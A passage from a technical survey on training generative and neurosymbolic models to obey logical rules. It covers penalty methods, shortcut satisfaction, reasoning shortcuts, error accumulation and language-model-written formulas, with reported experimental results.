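| Test | Valid training data | Target | Plain flow model | Primal-dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two regions in the plane | 96% | 99.5% | 96.37% | 99.51% |
| Ball, 8 dimensions | 100% | 99.92% | 97.63% | 99.91% |
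| Ball, 20 dimensions | 100% | 99.75% | 90.92% | 99.76% |
| Chaotic wave, exact data | 100% | 98% | 14.19% | 97.74% |
| Chaotic wave, degraded data | 39.47% | 90% | 9.82% | 90.48% |
| Fingerprints with connected ridges | 67.84% | 99% | 72.74% | 99.28% |
| Stable small molecules | 95.2% | 60% | 32.77% | 48.75% |

The method came within half a percentage point of the target in every test except the one on molecules. The target in that test was well below the validity of the data, so an ideal model would have met it simply by matching the data. Huan and colleagues attribute the miss to their general-purpose network, which lacks the chemistry-specific design of the leading molecule generators.

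Fidelity sometimes fell, but only slightly. In the 20-dimensional ball, the distance between samples and data rose from 0.0087 to 0.0101, while in eight dimensions it fell from 0.0193 to 0.0172. Three methods that guarantee validity reached 100% in both tests, but with larger distances (0.0144 to 0.0257 in 20 dimensions). For the exact wave data, one statistic moved further from the data and another much closer.

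An ideal correction makes every valid output more likely, so it should improve the model's fit to the valid training images. On the fingerprints, the fit became slightly worse, which the formula for the constraint's cost does not explain. An earlier fixed-weight method by an overlapping team reached only 88.14% validity on the fingerprints and fitted the images far worse.

The theory guarantees that validity eventually reaches at least b minus an error term, which shrinks as the flow model and its training improve. The proof covers only data whose validity is below the target, and it assumes that validity is measured exactly. The constants in the error term depend on unknown properties of the model, so the theorem cannot be used to predict how close a given run will come. Step sizes ranged from 2 to 500 across the experiments, with the largest for the ball tests, because targets close to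 100% need a very large λ. The predictor needs both valid and invalid samples to learn from, so it cannot be trained if the flow model never produces a valid one.

### Training only on valid data

Discarding invalid examples removes the conflict between fitting the data and obeying the rule, and leaves no constraint weight to set. But the model must still learn the rule from the remaining examples, and in Huan and colleagues' tests, described in the first section, filtering left it short of the target. In the two-dimensional test, its distance from the ideal distribution was 0.1156, compared with 0.1384 for training on all the data and 0.1096 for the primal-dual method.

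On the degraded wave data, filtering raised validity only to about a third, while the primal-dual method reached 90.48% using every patch. An invalid patch is mostly correct, since only every ninth position was replaced by an interpolated value, so it still carries information about what waves look like. The yes-or-no check then corrects for the errors in the data.

### Penalties that reward any valid output

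Even with the right weight, a penalty may not control which valid outputs the model produces. A model trained with the semantic loss alone drifts towards whichever valid output was most probable at the start.

*Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning* (2023) studies the equivalent problem in classification, where any one of several answers counts as correct. Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires show that the semantic loss is a special case of this setting, and restate that paper's "winner-take-all" theorem. The theorem concerns networks that turn one score per outcome into probabilities that sum to 1. With "A only" at 0.28 and "B only" at 0.18, one training step raises their scores by amounts proportional to 0.33 and 0.21. The likelier answer gets the larger increase because it is already likelier, so its lead grows. The proof covers a single-layer network, but experiments show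 the same effect in deeper ones.

*Semantic Objective Functions* (Mendez-Lucero, Bojorquez Gallardo and Belle, 2024) replaces the semantic loss's many minima with one by penalising the model's distance from a target distribution built from the rule. The target normally gives every valid output the same probability. The distance can be KL(target ‖ model), which is infinite for a model that always answers "A only", even though that model's semantic loss is zero. It can also be the Fisher–Rao distance, the arccosine of Σ √(target × model), which stays finite.

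They tested both on the two-switch rule, using a model with a probability for each of the four outcomes and no training data. The error is the KL divergence from the even mix after 2,000 steps.

| Starting distribution | Semantic loss | KL penalty | Fisher–Rao penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One valid outcome only | 4.01 | 0.00046 | 0.00002 |
| One invalid outcome only | 3.49 | 0.00097 | 0.00001 |
| Both valid outcomes and one invalid, equally likely | 0.022 | 0.00078 | 0.00002 |
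| All four equally likely | 0.0011 | 0.00082 | 0.00001 |

The semantic loss did well when the model initially gave the two valid outcomes equal probability, because training had no initial difference to amplify. When the model started with nearly all its probability on one valid outcome, the loss was already near zero, so the probabilities barely changed.

The new penalties were also less sensitive to the weight λ when Mendez-Lucero and colleagues trained image classifiers with the rule "exactly one class is true". With a large λ, the semantic loss drove accuracy below 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Accuracy with the new penalties never fell below 94%, which must refer to the digit images, since the best result on clothing was 88%. At each method's best weight, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. The results do not measure variety because the models are classifiers.

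An even target also reduces fidelity. The KL penalty is equivalent to adding artificial examples, drawn evenly from the valid outputs, to the training data, so the best flexible model is (data + λ × target)/(1 + λ). With the original two-switch data and λ = 4.4, validity is 90%, but the ratio of "A only" to "B only" moves from 61:39 to 51:49. The semantic loss with the same weight would give the same validity without changing the ratio, if the model is flexible and training finds the optimum. For molecules, an even spread over everything chemically possible would look nothing like the training set. The framework also allows the valid part of the data as a target, which would preserve the proportions among valid outputs, as the corrected distribution in posterior regularisation does. The method also needs a list of the valid outputs or a practical way to sum over them.

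Experiments with text generation show a similar pattern. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) compares ways of fine-tuning a language model to satisfy constraints. Rewarding only constraint satisfaction met the constraints quickly but made the texts much more repetitive. Adding a KL penalty for diverging from the original model reduced this problem but did not prevent it, and training became unstable. Training towards an explicit target distribution preserved the variety of the texts.

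### Measuring the cost

A single score can hide these losses. In the table for independent switches, validity rises steadily from 52% to 91% while "B only" almost disappears. Training at several weights, including zero, and plotting validity against coverage and against fidelity reveals them. Two methods can be compared only at the same validity, or when one method's curve lies above the other's throughout.

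Rejection sampling from the model with λ = 0 is a useful extra point on the plot. For the independent switches, all of the resulting samples are valid, 29% are "B only", and each takes 1.9 attempts on average. Every penalised model in that table has lower validity and less variety, and saves at most one attempt per sample.

*Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data* (2023) uses such a plot to compare two GANs that learn from invalid designs as well as valid ones, with an extra loss that rewards variety. Raising the weight of that loss made the samples more like the data but less often valid, in both models and on both test problems. The model whose discriminator treats real, generated and invalid designs as separate classes satisfied the constraints significantly more often than the other at every non-zero weight, which a comparison at one weight could not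 have established. Kruszewski and colleagues likewise compare theorem provers by plotting coverage against precision.

If novelty is calculated as a share of the valid samples, a model with very few valid samples can score highly, so *Adversarial Learned Molecular Graph Inference and Generation* (2019) calculates it as a share of all samples. Even with this change, validity, uniqueness and novelty together could not clearly separate a random generator of molecules from trained ones, because none of them measures resemblance to the training data.

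General-purpose measures of fidelity and coverage have problems too. In another paper titled *Position* (2025), Räisä and colleagues tested the existing measures with simple sanity checks that had precise pass marks, and every measure failed many of them. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) proposes two new measures in response and tests them on the same benchmark. In that paper, rerunning the published code with different random seeds changed seven of the original results. When the kinds of valid output are known in advance, as with the switches or the five pairs of digits that add up to ten, counting how often each one appears avoids the problem.

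## Why outputs still break the rule after soft training

Even with a well-chosen penalty weight, a model still produces some invalid outputs. Some causes are specific to one technique, such as soft predicates whose gradients vanish far from the rule's boundary (see the section on fuzzy logic) or penalties that act on a predicted average instead of a finished sample (see the section on flow and diffusion models). Others affect soft training in general, and raising the penalty weight makes some of them worse.

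### Small errors in long outputs

Soft training controls average behaviour, so it barely constrains individual outputs. Suppose an output has 1,000 positions, the same local rule applies at each, and a model gets 99.9% of positions right, which is an average of one error per output. The share of valid outputs could be anywhere from 0%, if every output has exactly one error, to 99.9%, if one output in 1,000 is wrong everywhere and the rest are perfect. If errors are independent, it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and raising it to 99% would require the model to get 99.999% of positions right.

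The Mario levels show the effect on a small scale. Di Liello and colleagues applied their pipe rule to two-by-two windows of tiles, and a 14-by-28 level has 351 of them. Of the plain GAN's levels, 47.6% were valid, compared with 83.2% when the semantic loss was added. If errors in different windows were independent, 0.21% of windows would be wrong without the loss and 0.05% with it. The penalty would then have removed three-quarters of the local errors, yet one level in six was still invalid.

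A penalty also weakens as errors become rare. If a network applies a softmax to one score per outcome and gives an invalid outcome probability p, the gradient of the semantic loss with respect to that outcome's score is p. With one valid and one invalid outcome, plain gradient descent needs about nine times as many steps to cut p from 1% to 0.1% as to cut it from 50% to 1%.

Results from molecule generators show how errors are spread. By the usual measures, described in *SemlaFlow* (2024), an atom is stable if it has the correct number of bonds according to a lookup table, and a molecule is stable if all its atoms are. *Applications of Modular Co-Design for De Novo 3D Molecule Generation* (2025) reports both measures for generators of drug-like molecules, which have about 44 atoms on average. The middle column raises the atom stability in the first column to the power 44, which estimates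 molecule stability if atom errors were independent.

| Generator | Stable atoms | Stable molecules if errors were independent | Stable molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM, with bonds added by separate software | 97.8% | 38% | 40.3% |
| EGNN with cross product | 98.2% | 45% | 71.3% |
| MiDi | 99.7% | 88% | 89.7% |
| Megalodon-flow | 99.7% | 88% | 99.0% |

EDM and MiDi come close to the prediction for independent errors. In the other two models, errors cluster in fewer molecules. Megalodon-flow gets as many atoms wrong as MiDi, but the errors fall in 1% of its molecules instead of 10%, with about 13 unstable atoms in each. A user who discards invalid samples therefore loses far fewer of them when errors cluster. The absolute figures are somewhat uncertain, because *GEOM-Drugs Revisited* (2025) found that code errors and chemically wrong bond tables had inflated such scores, though correcting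 them did not change the ranking of the models.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that a language model's errors concentrate at a few decision points instead of falling evenly on all tokens. On this view, long texts need not go wrong, although people often conclude that they must by applying the same arithmetic to language models. If the number of decision points grew with the square root of the length, a text of 1,000 tokens would have about 32 of them, and an error rate of 0.1% at each would leave 97% of texts correct. They expect reliability to fall more slowly than exponentially, and to stop falling once the number of decision points stops growing. They also argue that a majority vote over several answers recovers so much accuracy because a model makes different mistakes in different samples.

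This reply fits questions with one answer and many acceptable wordings. It is weaker for rules that any token can break. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats a text as acceptable while its accumulated error stays within a budget. If the rule requires an exact match, the budget is zero and a single wrong token breaks the rule. A larger budget allows some errors, but each one uses up part of it and speeds up the decay. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) also rejects the formula that treats errors as independent. It proposes that small errors in the network's attention weights build up over the length of the context, and that a wrong token appears when the total crosses a threshold. Dependence between errors can therefore help, as in Megalodon-flow, or hurt.

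### Satisfying a rule by avoiding it

The rule "if A then B" holds whenever A is false, so a model can satisfy it by never producing A, as the generators that stopped drawing pipes did. In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured this problem in a digit classifier. They removed the labels from all training images of the digit 6 and gave the network a rule instead: if the image turned upside down is a 9, the image is a 6. Since about one image in ten is a 6, a network that never answers "6" can be at most about 90% accurate.

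| Training | Accuracy, all digits | Rule satisfied on sixes | Upside-down six not read as 9 | Six read as 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 89.4% | 27.4% | 27.4% | 0% |
| Semantic loss | 85.5% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 0% |
| DL2, another logic loss | 89.3% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 0% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 98.8% | 98.9% | 49.7% | 97.7% |

The semantic loss raised rule satisfaction from 27.4% to 97.0% without teaching the network to recognise a single 6. The network learned to stop classifying upside-down sixes as nines, and its accuracy fell, probably because it also became worse at recognising real nines. This was easier than learning to recognise sixes because no labelled example had the answer "6", so ordinary training had pushed the probability of that answer close to zero, where its gradient is tiny.

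Li and colleagues rewrite the rule as "not A, or B" and compute how badly each half fails. The penalty for the "or" is a weighted average of the two failures. The weights add up to 1, and training adjusts them for each image. Parts joined by "and" also get weights, but those move towards the part that fails worst. The rule's overall weight depends on the current average violation and grows as violations shrink.

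They prove that once the weights have settled, the penalty for an "or" equals the smaller of the penalties for its two halves. A network that never predicts a 9 would therefore have zero penalty, so the shortcut remains a perfect solution. The method seems to avoid it because both halves of the rule affect the network's training while the weights are still mixed. This does not rule the shortcut out, but the method also worked on a second collection of digits, where its accuracy was 80.2%, against 82.1% for a network trained with all labels and 48.7% for the semantic loss. On a harder task, predicting shortest distances in a graph, the method raised the share of predictions that obeyed the rules from 43.9% to 69.0%, so almost a third still broke them.

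Molecule generators can also satisfy a rule in unintended ways. A molecule is invalid if an atom has too many bonds, and *Learning Joint 2D & 3D Diffusion Models for Complete Molecule Generation* (2023) repeats a warning that a model can raise validity simply by making fewer bonds. Partly for this reason, stability measures require exactly the right number. A model can still score well on these by favouring common pairs of atoms at typical distances, regardless of the mix of atoms in real molecules. Validity also doesn't rule out samples made of several unconnected fragments, as *SemlaFlow* points out. The best protection is to report separately how often the rule's condition arises and how often its conclusion then holds, as the table above does.

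### Right answers from wrong symbols

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes models that avoid using the symbols from models that use them with the wrong meanings. The second problem is usually called a reasoning shortcut. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines it as a set of symbol predictions that fits the training data as well as possible but does not match the true symbols. More training on the same data cannot remove it, because the loss is already at its minimum.

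Suppose a network learns to read handwritten digits only from their sums, and the training set contains just 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums determine how it must read 0 and 1, but the other two allow six different readings of 2, 3 and 4. For example, a network that reads every 2 as a 3, every 3 as a 2 and every 4 as a 3 gets both sums right, since 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. For 3 + 4, the six readings give 11, 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, so only the correct reading gives the right answer. Adding the example 3 + 4 = 7 to the training set rules out the other five.

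*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) turns this kind of analysis into an algorithm. It traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, uses a logic solver to list every alternative reading, and adds rules one at a time until no alternative is left. Checking that no two symbols can be swapped does not rule out shortcuts, and the paper gives a counterexample in which they survive through longer cycles. Rock-paper-scissors has this kind of symmetry, since swapping rock and paper breaks the rules, but replacing rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock preserves them.

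Changing the loss does not remove shortcuts, which are unintended solutions that satisfy the rules perfectly. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) shows that the semantic loss has the same shortcuts as DeepProbLog, a logic programming system that trains on the likelihood of the labels. Fuzzy versions of the rules usually keep them too, because softening a rule preserves its perfect solutions.

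A reasoning shortcut in a generative model can stay hidden until someone changes the rule. VAEL's swapped digits, for example, became apparent only when subtraction replaced addition. Labelling the symbols themselves is the most reliable fix, but it is expensive for many tasks.

Without such labels, a model can at least avoid false confidence. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) defines a confusion set as the interpretations that the data cannot distinguish, and argues that a model should assign them equal probability. It lists three existing ways to do this: an ensemble of models trained to differ, a loss whose target is equal probability across the set, and a network that predicts all the symbols jointly. A single network that predicts each symbol independently cannot do this.

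### One or the other

A model that generates features independently can guarantee "A or B, but not both" only by choosing the same one every time (see the section on the semantic loss). If some training examples have A and others have B, soft training compromises between matching the data and obeying the rule, so the model produces some invalid outputs and less variety than the data.

Once a model has settled on one outcome, it is also hard to move it to another. Van Krieken and colleagues proved that for independent features, the perfect solutions of the semantic loss are usually disconnected from one another. With two switches and the rule "exactly one is on", there are two such solutions, "A only" and "B only". Any gradual change from one to the other must pass through a point where both switches are equally likely to be on, and there the output is valid at most 50% of the time. Gradient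 descent will not cross this barrier of higher loss, so whichever outcome led early on usually stays. For models that store a probability for every outcome, the loss is convex and has no such barriers.

The same limit prevents a model from representing its uncertainty about reasoning shortcuts. When pairs of digits are labelled only by whether they differ, the data fit both the correct reading and the one that swaps 0 and 1. A well-calibrated model that sees a 0 and a 1 would give (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of 0.5 each. An independent model would have to give each digit a 50% chance of being 1, which spreads probability evenly over all four pairs and gets the label right only half the time. Van Krieken and colleagues instead trained a network with one output per possible pair, using the KL penalty of Mendez-Lucero and colleagues, which targets equal probability for all consistent pairs.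 The network learned the 50:50 split and still labelled the pairs correctly. An independent model trained with the same penalty did not improve on its starting point.

Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires defend independence by pointing out that a logic program with independent random choices can represent any discrete distribution. For the switches, the program needs one extra coin that comes up heads 61% of the time, with the rules "A is on if heads" and "B is on if tails". van Krieken and colleagues accept this but reply that standard benchmarks come with a fixed program, and that in practice researchers rarely add such coins. Adding one moves the dependence into a latent variable, as the methods in the section on symbolic variables do.

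*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps independence but limits it to one small step at a time. The model starts with every symbol hidden and reveals them gradually. For the switches, the network first predicts both independently, with A on at 0.61 and B on at 0.39. The sampler keeps only the value of A and hides B again. The network then predicts B given A, and turns it on only if A is off. Every sample is valid, and the samples keep the 61:39 mix. Keeping both of the first predictions would have made only 52% of samples valid.

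The training data contain inputs and answers but no symbols. For each example, the method draws several candidate sets of symbols from the current model and keeps the set whose answer is closest to the correct answer. It then hides some of those symbols and trains the network to restore them and to reach the correct answer. Another term encourages the model to spread probability over different candidates. The table shows results on MNIST Half, a digit-sum task built so that the training data fit several interpretations of the symbols. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence in its symbols and how often they are right.

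| Model | Answers right | Symbols right | Answers right on shifted test data | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, semantic loss | 99.6% | 42.9% | 0.5% | 70.6% |
| Ensemble of independent models | 99.2% | 43.3% | 6.3% | 36.8% |
| Neurosymbolic diffusion | 99.1% | 71.2% | 28.3% | 4.6% |

All three methods perform equally well on the ordinary test. The diffusion model is much better calibrated, but calibration does not supply the missing information, and the model still fails on most of the shifted data. On a harder task of the same kind, it identified 20.3% of the symbols, compared with 0.3% for the semantic loss, but only 0.02% of its answers on shifted data were correct.

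The method also handles large problems. On 30-by-30 *Warcraft* maps, it found the lowest-cost path in 97.4% of cases, compared with 80.9% for the best earlier method that predicts costs in steps and assumes independence. In these tests, the network predicts the cost of each square and an ordinary shortest-path program finds the path, so every path is valid whatever costs the network predicts. Van Krieken and colleagues have shown this only for models that interpret an input, and they leave constrained generation to future work. Their method also needs either a compiled circuit or an answer that splits into separate parts, and its results depended heavily on the weights of the three loss terms.

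### Errors in the written rule

All these explanations assume that the formula expresses the intended rule. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, tested what happens when a language model writes the formula. They gave the model a plain-English description of a rule and a list of named variables, and asked for a logical formula, either directly or as a short Python program. The model could correct syntax errors in its result. A program then counted the assignments that satisfied the generated formula, an expert's formula, or both.

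A generated formula can be too permissive, too strict, or both. If the true rule is "exactly one of A and B is on", then "at least one is on" is too permissive because it also allows both to be on. "A is on and B is off" is too strict because it excludes the case where only B is on. "A is on" makes both mistakes.

The benchmark has 18 tasks, from driving scenes to Sudoku. The best language model was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. With a detailed description, its formula matched the expert's exactly on 16 of the 18 tasks. With a vaguer one, it produced 16 usable formulas, of which 9 matched. Most of the unusable formulas from this model and two smaller ones left out some of the variables. In a multiplication task, an 8-billion-parameter model left out 45 of the 102 variables. All 45 were for products that no two digits can have, such as 11 and 13, so the formula did not stop a network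 from predicting them. Bortolotti and colleagues tested only open-weight models, and stronger systems would probably make fewer mistakes.

They then used each formula once as a semantic loss with a weight of 1 and once in a semantic probabilistic layer, which gives every output that breaks the formula a probability of zero. The table shows the share of predictions that satisfied the true rule, for formulas written by the expert or from detailed descriptions.

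| Task | No rule | Semantic loss | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns of coloured shapes | 19% | 21–22% | 100% |
| Sudoku | 11% | 23–42% | 100% |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 63% | 70–73% | 100% |
| Driving scenes | 65% | 81–82% | 100% |
| Sushi rankings | 6% | 88–97% | 100% |

On the two hardest tasks, most predictions still broke the rule after training with the penalty. The researchers used the same penalty weight everywhere, so a higher one might have helped. The three formulas behind the Sudoku range are logically equivalent and should give the same loss, so the spread from 23% to 42% is probably due to randomness in training. Obeying the rule also didn't make the answers right. With the expert's formula, 88% of the sushi rankings obeyed the rule after training with the penalty, but their F1 score against the true rankings was only 0.18. On Sudoku, the penalty's F1 score (0.85) was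 slightly higher than the layer's (0.79), though results varied by more than this between runs.

A layer enforces its formula even when the formula is wrong. For the driving scenes, the formula that the 8-billion-parameter model wrote from the vaguer description contradicted the true rule, so every prediction satisfied the formula but broke the rule. Formulas that were too strict also made results much worse. In a second task with coloured shapes, one allowed only 2% of the valid assignments, and the layer's F1 score fell from 0.81 to 0.45. With a similarly strict formula, the penalty cut the share of predictions that satisfied the true rule from 66% to 42%, because the formula contradicted most of the training labels.

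Permissive formulas did little harm. One formula for sorting photographs into ten classes allowed 19 times as many assignments as it should have, yet the layer's F1 score fell by only 0.07, about as much as with a generated formula that was exactly right. The network learned from the labels to avoid the extra assignments.

A generative model learns from examples, with no labels to correct it. If the examples are valid, a formula that is too strict is easy to catch by testing it against them, because some will break it. Without this check, the model stops producing whole kinds of valid output while its measured validity stays at 100%. A formula that is too permissive passes the check, so someone has to look at outputs that satisfy it and notice what is wrong with them.
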